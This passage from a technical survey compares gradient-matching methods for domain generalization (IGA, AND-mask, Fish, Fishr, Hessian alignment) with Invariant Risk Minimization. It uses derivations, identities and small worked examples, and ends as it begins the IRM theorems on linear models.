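IGA is also hard to run on large datasets. Minibatch noise inflates its penalty, as it does the naive estimate of the IRMv1 penalty, but in IGA the noise adds up over all the parameters. Koyama and Yamaguchi therefore used all the training data at every step. They could not train a good invariant predictor with smaller batches, which kept them from applying IGA to standard image datasets such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

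### The AND-mask: dropping updates whose signs disagree

The AND-mask of Parascandolo and colleagues leaves the training objective alone and changes the update. For each parameter $j$, it compares the signs of the gradient in the $d$ environments:

$$m_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \left|\sum_e \operatorname{sign}(g_{e,j})\right| \geq \tau d, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad \theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta\, m_j\, \bar g_j.$$

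The threshold $\tau$ lies between 0 and 1. With ten environments and $\tau = 0.8$, a parameter is updated only if its gradient has the same sign in at least nine of them. At $\tau = 0$ the rule is ordinary gradient descent.

The mask comes from an analysis of what makes a solution "hard to vary". A minimum $\theta^*$ is *inconsistent* if training could move from it to parameter values where the risk in environment $B$ is very different, while the risk in environment $A$ hardly changes along the way. Parascandolo and colleagues show, under simplifying assumptions, that inconsistency is low when the risks in both environments curve in the same way around $\theta^*$. This suggests replacing the average of the gradients with their geometric mean, which slows training in directions where the curvatures differ. For curvatures of 1 and 0.05, the average is 0.525 and the geometric mean is 0.22.

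However, the geometric mean is undefined when signs differ, and a single zero stops all movement in that direction. Common optimizers such as Adam also rescale every component, so the exact size of the mean would hardly matter. The mask therefore only compares signs.

The mask removes noise well when there are many environments. If the gradient signs are random, they agree across all $d$ environments with probability $2^{1-d}$, which is 0.2% for ten environments but 50% for two. Parascandolo and colleagues tested the mask on CIFAR-10 with shuffled labels, treating each of the 80 images in a batch as its own environment. An ordinary network memorized the random labels, but raising the mask's threshold slightly prevented this. With the correct labels, both networks learned and generalized.

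In another test, the invariant pattern was a pair of intertwined spirals, and each environment had its own simple shortcut, as in the chess-book example. The AND-mask was the only method to reach perfect test accuracy in a comparison that included IRM. In Example 1, however, the gradient for $X_2$ at the invariant rule has the same sign in both environments, so the mask allows the update and the weight on this spurious feature grows.

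In theory, the AND-mask takes no more computation than ordinary gradient descent, but standard software adds up the gradients in a minibatch before their signs can be compared. In an experiment with 64 levels of the video game CoinRun, Parascandolo and colleagues worked around this by taking each batch from one level and comparing signs across successive steps. They consider the mask unlikely to be practical for all applications.

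In *Fishr*, Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021) object that the mask ignores the size of the gradients and creates "dead zones", where it blocks so many updates that training gets stuck. *SAND-mask* (2021) addresses both problems by replacing the zeros and ones with weights that also depend on how similar the gradients' magnitudes are. These weights allow a lower sign threshold, which reduces the risk of dead zones, while still favouring directions on which the environments agree. Ramé and colleagues put gradient surgery (Mansilla and colleagues, 2021) in the same group because it also updates parameters only where the gradients point the same way.

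*Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (2026) applies a gradient mask to reasoning distillation, in which a language model learns to reason from the output of another model. Its method shares the initials IGA with Koyama and Yamaguchi's but uses a different algorithm. A temperature controls how strongly the mask suppresses gradients. The paper derives a tighter bound on the error in new environments than the one for ERM, but a tighter bound does not guarantee a lower error. The bound also depends on the distance between the training and test distributions.

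### Fish: raising the inner product without second derivatives

Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, reward a large gradient inner product directly. For $S$ environments, their objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} R_s(\theta) - \gamma\, \frac{2}{S(S-1)} \sum_{i<j} g_i \cdot g_j,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the weight of the reward. Optimizing this directly is expensive. The gradient of $g_1 \cdot g_2$ is $H_1 g_2 + H_2 g_1$, where $H_e$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of $R_e$. Shi and colleagues also had to normalize the inner product in their direct version to stop the gradients from exploding, which fits the table above, where longer gradients earn a larger reward.

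Their algorithm, Fish, approximates the objective with ordinary gradient steps. One iteration goes as follows:

1. Make a copy $\tilde\theta$ of the current parameters $\theta$.
2. Put the environments in random order.
3. Draw a minibatch from the next environment and compute its gradient $\tilde g$ at $\tilde\theta$.
4. Update the copy, $\tilde\theta \leftarrow \tilde\theta - \alpha \tilde g$, and return to line 3 until every environment has had its turn.
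5. Move the real parameters part of the way towards the copy, $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon(\tilde\theta - \theta)$.

The inner product appears because line 3 computes each gradient after the first at parameters that the earlier steps have already updated. If it computed all the gradients at $\theta$, the procedure would amount to ordinary training.

#### The Taylor expansion

With two environments, the first inner step leads to $\theta - \alpha g_1$. Expanding the second gradient around $\theta$ gives

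$$\tilde g_2 = g_2(\theta - \alpha g_1) = g_2 - \alpha H_2 g_1 + O(\alpha^2).$$

The term $H_2 g_1$ is the change that the first step causes in the second environment's gradient. It is a product of a Hessian and a gradient, but Fish never computes a Hessian to get it. Adding up the two steps gives

$$\tilde\theta - \theta = -\alpha(g_1 + g_2) + \alpha^2 H_2 g_1 + O(\alpha^3).$$

In the opposite order, the second term is $\alpha^2 H_1 g_2$. Both orders are equally likely, and the minibatches are independent, so the average update is

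$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde\theta - \theta] = -\alpha(G_1 + G_2) + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} \nabla(G_1 \cdot G_2) + O(\alpha^3),$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the gradients on the full data. The first term lowers the two risks, as ERM does, and the second raises the inner product. (One equation in the published proof has the opposite sign in front of the second term, but the equations before and after it agree with this one.) With more environments, every pair contributes such a term. Theorem 3.1 of Shi and colleagues puts this as a limit: after subtracting the ERM part from the average update, the cosine of the angle between the remainder and the direction that increases the inner product fastest tends to 1 as $\alpha$ goes to zero.

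The theorem gives the direction of the extra term but not its size. Comparing the expansion with the objective shows that, for two environments, Fish behaves as if $\gamma = \alpha/4$. As $\alpha$ decreases and the approximation improves, the reward for a large inner product shrinks relative to the ERM term. In Example 1, this reward is too weak to keep Fish at the invariant rule. It would outweigh the pull towards $X_2$ only at a learning rate of about 0.036, at which training would diverge.

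Shi and colleagues derived a variant, SmoothFish, that controls the size of the extra term separately, but found that changing it made little difference. It is therefore unclear how much the inner product contributes to Fish's results. As a partial test, the same inner loop can be run on minibatches that randomly mix the environments, so that the steps no longer alternate between them. When Shi and colleagues did this, the effect depended on the dataset. On a synthetic task with ten environments, where colour predicted shape in training but not in the test, accuracy fell from 100% to 50%, the same as for ERM. On VLCS, a collection of photographs from four sources, accuracy was about the same with either grouping (77.6% against 77.7%).

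Fish avoids second derivatives, and in the synthetic task it was about ten times faster than direct optimization. Ramé and colleagues still call it impractical because, with n environments, it takes n times as long as ERM. Its inner steps have to run one after another, while ERM can process the batches from all environments together. When there are many environments, Shi and colleagues save time by sampling only a few for each inner loop.

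#### The four-feature example

To show what ERM misses, Shi and colleagues constructed a task with four binary features and a binary label. There are two training environments and one test environment, with the same three groups of examples in each:

- In 50% of the examples, all features are 0 and the label is 0.
- In 40%, the label is 1. The first feature is 1, and so is one other feature: the second in the first training environment, the third in the second and the fourth in the test environment.
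- In 10%, only the first feature is 1. The label is 1 for 30% of these examples and 0 for the rest.

The first feature predicts the label with 93% accuracy everywhere. In the first training environment, the second feature does better, with 97%, but in the other two environments it reaches only 57%. A linear classifier trained on both training environments gave these results:

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Weights on the four features | Constant |
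|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97% | 57% | 2.8, 3.3, 3.3, 0.0 | −2.7 |
| Fish, and direct optimization of the inner product (same results) | 93% | 93% | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.0 | −0.4 |

ERM puts most of its weight on the spurious features, whereas Fish gives the largest weight to the invariant one. The difference in accuracy depends on how each model classifies examples in which only the first feature is 1. In training, 70% of these examples have label 0. A model cannot distinguish them from the large group of positive test examples, because the fourth feature is always 0 in training and its weight stays at zero. A model that predicts 0 for both groups reaches 97% accuracy in training and 57% in the test, while a model that predicts 1 reaches 93% in both. The published weights give both groups a score of 0.1 under ERM and 0.0 under Fish, but they are rounded too coarsely to show how far either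 score is from the decision threshold.

Shi and colleagues also use the example to criticize IGA. The best ERM solution here is optimal in each training environment, so every environment's gradient is zero. The gradient variance is therefore also zero, and IGA's penalty does not favour any other solution. (IRM's condition does not exclude this solution either, because the examples that reveal a spurious feature occur in only one environment.) They argue that Fish avoids the problem because it favours other solutions as long as the gradients align.

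The criticism of IGA is correct, but part of it also applies to Fish. Where all the gradients are zero, $\nabla(G_1 \cdot G_2)$ is also zero, and the average Fish update vanishes to the order of the expansion. Fish can only avoid the ERM solution by taking a different path before reaching it. If so, the stage of training at which Fish starts should matter. The evidence for this is mixed. Shi and colleagues got the best results on tumour images by starting Fish from an ERM model that had not yet converged, but on satellite images a converged model was the better starting point.

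### Fishr: matching the spread of individual gradients

IGA, the AND-mask and Fish all average the gradients within an environment before comparing them, which discards any disagreement between its examples. Fishr keeps this information. For each environment, it computes the gradient $g_e^i$ of every example $i$ and the variance of these gradients, separately for each parameter:

$$v_e = \frac{1}{n_e - 1} \sum_{i=1}^{n_e} (g_e^i - g_e)^2.$$

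The square applies to each component, so $v_e$ is a vector with one entry per parameter. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the mean squared distance of these vectors from their average. Two environments can have the same mean gradient but different $v_e$, and vice versa.

Ramé and colleagues derive the Fishr penalty from the inconsistency score behind the AND-mask. If two environments share a minimum and have diagonal Hessians, the score depends on the difference between their risks and on the largest ratio of their curvatures in any direction. When that ratio is large, a small parameter change can barely affect the risk in one environment but raise it much more in the other. Matching the Hessians would therefore lower the score, but calculating them for a whole network takes too much compute, so Fishr matches gradient variances instead.

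Three approximations connect the Hessian to $v_e$. The first replaces the Hessian with the *Fisher information*, the average of $g g^\top$ over labels drawn from the model's own predictions, where $g$ is the gradient of the log-probability that the model gives to a label. The second uses the true labels instead, giving the *empirical* Fisher information. The third replaces this matrix with the covariance of the gradients. The two are proportional at a stationary point, because the mean gradient there is zero. The diagonal of the covariance is $v_e$.

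Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that replacing labels drawn from the model's predictions with true labels is not fully justified in theory, because it requires those predictions to approach the true label probabilities. They tested the result on images of coloured digits. For a network trained with ERM, the cosine similarity between the diagonal of the Hessian and the gradient variance was above 0.996 in both training environments. The squared distance between the environments' Hessian diagonals fell from 0.29 with ERM to 0.00027 with Fishr, so matching the gradient variances also nearly matched the curvatures in this small network.

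Fishr also pushes the environments' risks closer together. The gradient with respect to the last layer's constant term is the prediction error, and Ramé and colleagues prove that the corresponding part of the penalty compares the environments' mean squared errors. Equal risks are a reasonable target if the labels are equally noisy in every environment, as in the coloured digits. But the invariant rule of Example 1 has errors of 10 and 20, so penalizing the difference counts against it.

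Fishr draws a batch from each environment and computes the risks. It then computes each example's gradient for the last layer only, updates a moving average of the gradient variances and, after a warm-up period of ordinary training, adds the penalty to the risk. Restricting the penalty to the last layer limits the extra training time and memory. On PACS, a dataset of photographs and drawings in seven classes, that layer has 14,343 parameters, and Fishr added 2.7% to the training time and 0.2% to the memory. On DomainNet, which has 345 classes, the layer has 706,905 parameters, and Fishr added 6.5% to the training time and 7.0% to the memory. Using the full covariance matrix for the DomainNet layer, instead of only the variances, would have required about 500 billion entries.

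### Hessian alignment: matching the curvature itself

As training converges, the gradients shrink towards zero and there is less and less left to match, whereas the curvature remains. Hemati, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization*, prove a bound that involves the curvature directly. Suppose that a source environment $S$ and a target environment $T$ have the same optimal last layer $\theta^*$. Near that optimum, the excess risk in each environment is approximately

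$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta^*)^\top H\,(\theta - \theta^*).$$

Now take any last layer whose risk in $S$ is within $\delta_S$ of the minimum. If the risk in $S$ has curvature of at least $\mu$ in every direction, the squared distance to $\theta^*$ is at most $2\delta_S/\mu$. The excess risk in $T$ can then exceed the excess risk in $S$ by at most

$$\frac{\delta_S}{\mu}\, \|H_T - H_S\|_2,$$

up to terms of higher order, where the norm is the largest curvature difference in any direction. (The published theorem sets $\delta$ equal to $2\delta_S/\mu$, but by its own proof this is $\delta^2$.)

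The theorem depends heavily on the assumption of a common optimum, meaning that the best predictor for the training environments is also the best one for a new environment. Whether this holds is the main uncertainty in domain generalization. Under this assumption, the theorem limits the harm from stopping slightly short of the optimum. The Hessian of the target environment is also unknown, so the method aligns the Hessians of the training environments with one another.

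Hemati and colleagues show that, for a linear last layer with cross-entropy loss, the gradients contain the prediction errors and the products of those errors with the features. The Hessians contain the predicted probabilities and their products with the features and with pairs of features. Aligning gradients and Hessians across environments therefore partly matches the feature distributions, which can do harm when label proportions shift.

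To avoid computing full Hessians, they propose two approximations. One matches the product of each environment's Hessian and its gradient, which takes only two rounds of backpropagation but loses its force as the gradient approaches zero. The other uses Hutchinson's method, which estimates the diagonal $D_e$ of the Hessian from its products with random vectors of plus and minus ones. The objective is then

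$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_e \left[ R_e + \alpha \|D_e - \bar D\|^2 + \beta \|g_e - \bar g\|^2 \right],$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights and $\bar D$ is the average diagonal. If $\alpha = 0$, what remains is the simplified form of IGA, applied to the last layer. With 100 random vectors per environment, Hutchinson's method took about four times as long to train as ERM on a small network for coloured digits, and Fishr about 1.7 times as long.

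An ablation on PACS, with sketches as the unseen environment, suggests that aligning Hessians contributes more than aligning gradients. Accuracy was 77.0% with gradient alignment alone, 79.4% with Hessian alignment alone and 81.4% with both. The ablation covers only one environment of one dataset, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

Chen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Moment Alignment*, compute the last layer's gradients and Hessians exactly from formulas instead of estimating them. Their algorithm has a faster version and a version that uses less memory. They also extend the theory to several training environments and to derivatives of any order, and part of it no longer requires a common optimum. Their bound does not require knowing the target's Hessian, but it assumes that the target is a mixture of the training environments. They defend this assumption by noting that a mixture of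 enough Gaussian distributions can approximate any smooth distribution. With only a few training environments, however, the mixtures cover only a narrow range of new distributions, and the bound has the same limitation as robust training.

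## How far IRM and gradient matching are the same

IRM and gradient matching are partly the same method. IRM's penalty is a squared gradient, and gradient matching also uses the gradients of the environments. When the last layer of a network fits the pooled data as well as it can, IRM's penalty for a linear classifier equals the between-environment gradient variance. With two environments, the gradient inner product is then the same number with a minus sign. When the last layer fits the pooled data less well, the three quantities differ, apart from that minus sign, by multiples of the squared length of the average gradient.

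### Two identities

Let the classifier $w$ have one weight for each feature in $\Phi(X)$, and let $g_e = \nabla_w R_e(w \circ \Phi)$ be the gradient of the risk in environment $e$ with respect to these weights only. There are $n$ environments, and $\bar g$ is the average of their gradients. If the loss is convex in $w$, the classifier is optimal in every environment exactly when every $g_e$ is zero. The mean squared length

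$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_e \|g_e\|^2$$

therefore measures how far IRM's condition is from holding. For the squared error, $P$ is, up to a constant factor, the normal-equation penalty that Arjovsky and colleagues derived before they reduced the classifier to the number 1.

Let $V$ be the gradient variance. Expanding the square gives

$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_e \|g_e - \bar g\|^2 = P - 2\,\bar g \cdot \bar g + \|\bar g\|^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P = V + \|\bar g\|^2.$$

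The other identity comes from squaring the sum of the gradients. This produces every product of two gradients, including the product of each gradient with itself, so

$$\sum_{i \neq j} g_i \cdot g_j = \Big\|\sum_e g_e\Big\|^2 - \sum_e \|g_e\|^2.$$

Shi and colleagues use it to compute the inner products without going through all the pairs. Let $A$ be the average inner product over pairs of different environments, which is the quantity their objective rewards. Dividing by $n(n-1)$ and substituting for $P$ gives

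$$A = \|\bar g\|^2 - \frac{V}{n-1}.$$

Each method can now be written as a penalty on the same two ingredients.

| Quantity that training pushes down | Weight on V | Weight on the squared average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| P, IRM's penalty for a full linear classifier | 1 | 1 |
| V, the penalty in IGA | 1 | 0 |
| −A, the negative inner product | 1/(n−1) | −1 |

All three penalize disagreement between the environments, but they treat the average gradient differently. IRM penalizes it, IGA's penalty does not depend on it, and the inner product rewards it. This comparison follows from the two identities alone and does not come from the papers on these methods.

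Minibatch noise kept Koyama and Yamaguchi from training IGA on small batches. The identities also suggest a way to remove the bias that this noise adds to estimates of $V$. Since $V = \frac{n-1}{n}(P - A)$, it is enough to estimate $P$ and $A$ without bias, and products of gradients from two independent minibatches do this. The two minibatches come from the same environment for $P$, as in the estimator for IRMv1, and from different environments for $A$. The resulting estimate of $V$ would still be noisy, and the noise could be large in a network with millions of parameters.

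### When the penalties coincide

If $w$ minimizes the pooled risk for the current features, then $\bar g = 0$, so $V = P$ and $A = -P/(n-1)$. Reducing the gradient variance, raising the inner product and reducing IRM's penalty are then equivalent. All three penalties also push the features and the classifier in the same direction, because $\|\bar g\|^2$ is at its minimum when $\bar g = 0$ and so has zero slope there. A gradient-matching penalty on the last layer, switched on after ordinary training has converged, should therefore initially have the same effect as IRM's linear penalty.

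It may not continue that way, because the penalty also moves $w$ away from the pooled optimum. If training minimizes the pooled risk plus $\lambda V$, it can come to rest only where

$$\bar g = -\lambda \nabla_w V,$$

and the right-hand side is usually not zero. The exception is a point where the gradients match exactly. $V$ cannot be negative, so its slope is zero wherever $V = 0$, and the equation then gives $\bar g = 0$. Every $g_e$ is therefore zero, and the classifier is optimal in every environment. In other words, exact gradient matching on the last layer does imply IRM's condition for linear classifiers, provided that $\lambda$ is finite and training has converged in $w$. Without convergence, the gradients may be equal and far from zero.

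IRMv1 does not fit this description well because it never trains $w$. It also checks less than $P$ does. The derivative that it squares is $w \cdot g_e$, the component of the gradient along the classifier (times the length of $w$), in line with Theorem 4. Splitting its average square in the same way gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_e (w \cdot g_e)^2 = \mathrm{Var}_e(w \cdot g_e) + (w \cdot \bar g)^2.$$

At the pooled optimum, the IRMv1 penalty is therefore also a variance of gradients, but only in one direction. With a thousand features, the gradients could differ in the other 999 directions without changing the penalty.

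On the other hand, IRMv1 avoids the rescaling loophole that led Arjovsky and colleagues to fix the classifier. When the last layer is trainable, shrinking the features and enlarging $w$ to compensate reduces $P$, $V$ and $A$ but leaves $w \cdot g_e$ unchanged. A method that matches last-layer gradients therefore needs another way to limit the scale of the features, such as weight decay.

### A model with two binary inputs

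A model from Kamath and colleagues is small enough that we can compute all these quantities by hand. The label $Y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One input, $X_1$, stands for the shape of a handwritten digit and differs from the label 25% of the time in every environment. The other, $X_2$, stands for the digit's colour and differs from the label 10% of the time in one training environment, 20% in the other, and 90% in the test environment. The loss is half the squared error.

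ERM learns the weights (0.291, 0.598) on digit and colour, so the sign of its prediction follows the colour, and it is wrong 90% of the time in the test environment. The invariant predictor has the weights (0.5, 0). Kamath and colleagues give these predictors and their test losses, and they note that IRM with a scalar classifier finds the invariant one here. (If the digit is a more reliable signal than in this example, IRMv1 can go wrong.)

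Their paper does not list the gradients on the two weights, but these follow from the definition of the model. If the colour disagrees with the label at rate $\beta$ and $c = 1 - 2\beta$, the gradient for the rule $aX_1 + bX_2$ is

$$g_e = \left(a + \tfrac{c}{2}b - \tfrac12,\;\; b + \tfrac{c}{2}a - c\right),$$

with $c = 0.8$ and $c = 0.6$ in the two training environments. The table gives the results for four rules, with the IRMv1 penalty averaged over the two environments.

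| Weights on digit and colour | Gradient, c = 0.8 | Gradient, c = 0.6 | IRMv1 penalty | P | V | A | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0), invariant | (0, −0.6) | (0, −0.45) | 0 | 0.281 | 0.0056 | 0.27 | 0.375 |
| (0.291, 0.598), ERM | (0.030, −0.085) | (−0.030, 0.085) | 0.0018 | 0.0082 | 0.0082 | −0.0082 | 0.985 |
| (0, 0), always zero | (−0.5, −0.8) | (−0.5, −0.6) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.5 |
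| (2, 0), digit only, too strong | (1.5, 0) | (1.5, 0) | 9 | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 | 1.5 |

In the ERM row, $P$, $V$ and $-A$ are all 0.0082, which shows the equivalence. The IRMv1 penalty is smaller because only part of the disagreement lies along $w$.

At the invariant predictor, both gradients are negative for the colour weight, so a training step in either environment would increase it. Colour helps in both environments, but by different amounts. The gradient variance measures only this difference, which accounts for just 2% of $P$. A positive inner product is therefore weak evidence of invariance. Shi and colleagues argue that when two gradients point in a similar direction, a step along either one learns features that are invariant across the two environments. Here the inner product is 0.27, but the step would make the model use colour.

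As in Example 1, the predictor that always outputs zero has an even higher inner product, 0.73. The average gradient contributes 0.74 and the disagreement contributes −0.01.

For the gradient variance, the general formula in this model is

$$V = 0.0025\left[(a-2)^2 + b^2\right],$$

so its level curves are circles around (2, 0). This is the same point at which the variance vanishes in Koyama and Yamaguchi's linear example, and the reason is similar. At $a = 2$, the prediction from the digit is so large that its correlation with colour exactly cancels the correlation between colour and label, and neither environment has any use for colour. IGA's provisional gradient step corrects the scale: a step of size 1 along the average gradient leads from (2, 0) to (0.5, 0).

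#### The same predictor with a different representation

The gradients at (0.5, 0) are large because colour is still available as a feature. If $\Phi$ passes on only the digit, the remaining weight $a$ has the gradient $a - 0.5$ in both environments, so $V$ is zero for every $a$, and $P$ is zero at $a = 0.5$. If $\Phi$ passes on only the colour, the gradient is $b - c$, and $V$ is 0.01 for every $b$. The gradient variance of the last layer therefore distinguishes the two features correctly, as long as the representation contains only one of them.

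In between, the effect depends on the method. Let the representation be $(X_1, kX_2)$ and hold the classifier at (0.5, 0), so that $k$ controls how much colour the representation contains without affecting the predictions. IRM's penalty is then $0.281k^2$ and the gradient variance is $0.0056k^2$. Minimizing either pushes $k$ towards zero, though the variance pushes fifty times more weakly. The inner product is $0.27k^2$, so rewarding it has the opposite effect to IRM, increasing $k$ and making colour more prominent in the representation.

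The example also shows that the result depends on which parameters' gradients a method compares. The predictor $0.5X_1$ can be a classifier on top of a representation that has discarded colour, and then the last-layer gradients are zero. It can also be a network in which the weights 0.5 and 0 are part of the representation. IRM places no condition on the gradients of those weights, except that the solution should minimize the pooled risk within the constraint. A method that matches gradients over all parameters compares (0, −0.6) with (0, −0.45), which differ even though the last layer is optimal in both environments.

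IGA belongs to this group because Koyama and Yamaguchi do not separate the invariant feature from the predictor built on it. Fish also uses all the parameters, whereas Hessian alignment and, on large networks, Fishr use only the last layer. Ramé and colleagues suggest that this restriction may also help on real images, because the lower layers may need to adapt to differences such as those between photographs and drawings. They add that the last layer has so few parameters that the other layers could outweigh its contribution to a penalty on the whole network.

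#### What a strong penalty does

Comparing values at a few points doesn't show where training would end up, but for this model one can calculate the minimum of the pooled risk plus each penalty, with both inputs kept as features. The limits in the next table follow from the model's definition and are not results from the papers.

| Term added to the pooled risk | Weights as its coefficient grows | Error rate when colour is reversed |
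|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 penalty | (0.5, 0) | 25% |
| P, full linear penalty | (0.298, 0.592) | 90% |
| V, gradient variance | (2, 0) | 25% |
| −A, negative inner product | Close to ERM at first; no minimum above 0.37 | 90% while a minimum exists |

With the full linear penalty, the solution stays near the ERM solution because no pair of weights on both inputs is optimal in both environments. The penalty can reach zero only if $\Phi$ discards colour, so the penalty alone cannot replace the search for a representation. IRMv1 reaches the right answer without removing an input because its condition is weaker.

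Penalizing the gradient variance can produce a good classifier even though its predictions have the wrong scale. As $\lambda$ grows, the weight on the digit rises and the weight on colour falls. The two are equal at $\lambda = 20$, and beyond that point the sign of the prediction follows the digit. The model then classifies 75% of examples correctly in every environment, as many as the invariant predictor does. As $\lambda \to \infty$, however, its squared-error loss approaches 1.5, three times that of always predicting zero. The penalty therefore works here if one needs only the class, but not if one also needs a well-scaled prediction.

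Rewarding the inner product hardly moves the minimum when the coefficient is small. The minimum is at (0.292, 0.598) with a coefficient of 0.1 and at (0.298, 0.597) with 0.3. Above about 0.37, the reward for long gradients grows faster than the risk, and the weights can increase without limit. Shi and colleagues prevented this kind of explosion by normalizing the inner product. The implicit coefficient in Fish is much smaller. At an inner learning rate of 0.1 it is 0.025, and the minimum agrees with ERM to three decimal places.

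If normalizing means dividing by the lengths of the two gradients, the reward becomes the cosine of the angle between them. At the invariant predictor the gradients are parallel and the cosine has its maximum value of 1, slightly above the 0.991 at the zero predictor. But it is also 1 for the rule (0, 1), which predicts the label from colour alone. The gradients there are (−0.1, 0.2) and (−0.2, 0.4), and the pooled risk is 0.30, against 0.375 for the invariant predictor. A combination of pooled risk and cosine therefore prefers the colour rule to the invariant one at every setting of the coefficient. (The four-feature example, where Fish succeeded, differs in that each spurious feature appears in only one environment, so the environments have less reason to agree on it.)

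### Fishr compares a different quantity

Fishr compares how widely the gradients of individual examples spread within each environment, so it does not fit into the table of two ingredients. For environments of equal size, the total variance of all individual gradients is the average variance within environments plus $V$. IGA penalizes $V$. Fishr requires the within-environment variance of each parameter's gradient to be the same in every environment, but does not penalize the total variance.

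IRM's condition does not imply this. In Example 1, the predictor with $\Phi = X_1$ and coefficient 1 is optimal at both noise levels. Its average gradient is zero in both environments, so $P$ and $V$ are also zero. The gradient of a single example is $-2X_1$ times the noise in $Y$, and its variance is $4\sigma^4$, which is 400 in one environment and 1,600 in the other. Fishr would penalize this predictor heavily, although it satisfies IRM's condition exactly.

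In the two-bit model, by contrast, a close relative of Fishr finds the invariant predictor. Ramé and colleagues report that Fishr performed about as well when they left out the centring, that is, when they compared average squared gradients instead of variances. With inputs of 1 and −1, the squared gradient on either weight is simply the squared prediction error, so comparing its average across environments means comparing their risks. The difference between the two risks is

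$$R_1 - R_2 = 0.1\,b\,(a-2),$$

which is zero if the rule ignores colour or if $a = 2$. Among these rules, (0.5, 0) has the lowest pooled risk, so a strong penalty leads there. With centring, the penalty at (0.5, 0) is 0.006 if colour is still a feature and zero if $\Phi$ has discarded it. (Fishr normally uses cross-entropy, for which these formulas would not be exact.)

The method least similar to IRM algebraically can therefore give the same solution, at least when the invariant predictor has the same risk in every environment.

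### What the papers say about IRM

Koyama and Yamaguchi make the strongest claim. They write that when the label is a category, their formulation agrees with the general form of IRM, though not with IRMv1, and that their theory therefore justifies IRM for non-linear classification. The claimed agreement is plausible for the constrained problem from which they derive IGA. That problem fixes the whole distribution of the label given the feature, while IRM fixes only its average. But when a category is encoded as zeros and ones, the averages are the class probabilities, which determine the whole distribution.

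The agreement does not automatically carry over to the penalty that IGA trains with, because the penalty compares gradients instead of distributions. In the two-bit model, where the label is categorical, switching from the squared to the logistic loss makes this mismatch worse. With the logistic loss and both inputs available, the environments' average gradients on the colour weight differ at all finite weights. This is because examples whose colour fits the label always act to raise the weight, the others always act to lower it, and the environments mix the two groups in different proportions (90 to 10 and 80 to 20). IGA can still favour one rule over another, but it cannot satisfy the gradient condition in this model unless the representation discards colour.

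Shi and colleagues claim less similarity between the two methods. They share IRM's aim of exploiting invariant features, but describe gradient matching as an alternative to hard constraints on what should be invariant. They say that IRM looks for an invariant predictor, while their objective looks for an invariant gradient direction. This is consistent with the algebra, since parallel gradients need not be zero.

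Ramé and colleagues divide methods into those that seek agreement in features, in predictors and in gradients. They put IRM in the second group and Fishr in the third. They say that restricting Fishr to the last layer is consistent with the IRM condition. This is true of the choice of parameters, but the two methods compare different quantities. Ramé and colleagues also assume in their theoretical analysis that the gradient of every environment is zero at the solution. For the last layer, this is already IRM's condition with a linear classifier, so the analysis explains what Fishr might add once that condition holds, but not how training would satisfy it. On coloured digits, they got the highest test accuracy by applying the penalty only to the layers below the classifier. They conclude that a method can reduce the effect of a shift without explicitly forcing the predictor to be optimal in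 all environments at once.

Hemati and colleagues claim in their abstract that their analysis explains why IRM, Fish, IGA and Fishr succeed, because all four regularize part of the last layer's gradient or Hessian. Their table of what each method aligns has no row for IRM, but their gradient formulas are enough to derive one. IGA and Fish are meant to align the average prediction error, and its average product with each feature, across environments. IRM with a full linear classifier requires all these averages to be zero in each environment, while IRMv1 requires only one weighted combination of them to be zero in each environment.

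The Hessian relates differently to IRM. Its formula contains no labels, so it cannot be used alone to detect a change in a feature's relation to the label. In the two-bit model with the squared loss, the Hessian is the same in both environments whether the representation consists only of colour or only of the digit.

Combining Hessians with gradients gives a stronger result. Hemati and colleagues remark that gradient alignment is often necessary to bring about the common optimum that their theorem assumes. For the squared error, one can say exactly when it is sufficient. The gradient in environment $e$ is

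$$g_e = H_e\,(w - w_e^*),$$

where $w_e^*$ is the best classifier in that environment. If two environments have the same invertible Hessian and the same gradient at a single point $w$, their best classifiers must be identical, even if neither gradient is zero. Matching both therefore implies that some linear classifier is optimal in both environments, which matching gradients alone does not.

The rule (2, 0) illustrates the difference. Its gradients match, but the best classifiers of the two environments are (0.214, 0.714) and (0.352, 0.495). The full Hessians differ, with off-diagonal entries of 0.4 in one environment and 0.3 in the other. Their diagonals are identical, so the version of Hessian alignment that compares only diagonals would not detect this. Matching full Hessians is also stricter than IRM. In Example 1, the Hessian for $X_1$ is 20 in one environment and 40 in the other, so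 requiring an exact match would rule out the invariant feature. With cross-entropy, the Hessian changes with $w$, and the argument holds only approximately, near the best classifiers.

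## Theorems on when IRM finds the invariant predictor

In Example 1 and in the two-bit model, two environments were enough for IRM's condition to exclude every predictor except the invariant predictor and the zero predictor. Both models have only two inputs. More inputs allow more combinations of spurious features, some of which may look invariant in training but change in a new environment. A theorem about IRM therefore has to state how many training environments are enough and how they must relate to unseen environments.

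### Theorem 9: linear models

Arjovsky and colleagues divide the problem in two. If a predictor has low training error and is invariant across all environments, standard bounds limit its error in new ones. What remains is to show that invariance across the training environments implies invariance across all of them. Theorem 9 does this for data of the form

$$Y = \gamma \cdot Z_1 + \varepsilon, \qquad X = S(Z_1, Z_2).$$

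Here $Z_1$ contains the invariant features, and $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean zero that is independent of $Z_1$. The spurious features $Z_2$ may correlate with $Z_1$ and with the noise differently in each environment. The learner receives only the $d$ inputs $X$, which the matrix $S$ produces by mixing $Z_1$ and $Z_2$. The theorem assumes that some matrix $\tilde S$ recovers $Z_1$ from $X$, so the invariant predictor is linear in the inputs, with weights $v^* = \tilde S^\top \gamma$. Unlike the theory of invariant causal prediction, the theorem doesn't need Gaussian data, a causal graph or particular kinds of intervention.

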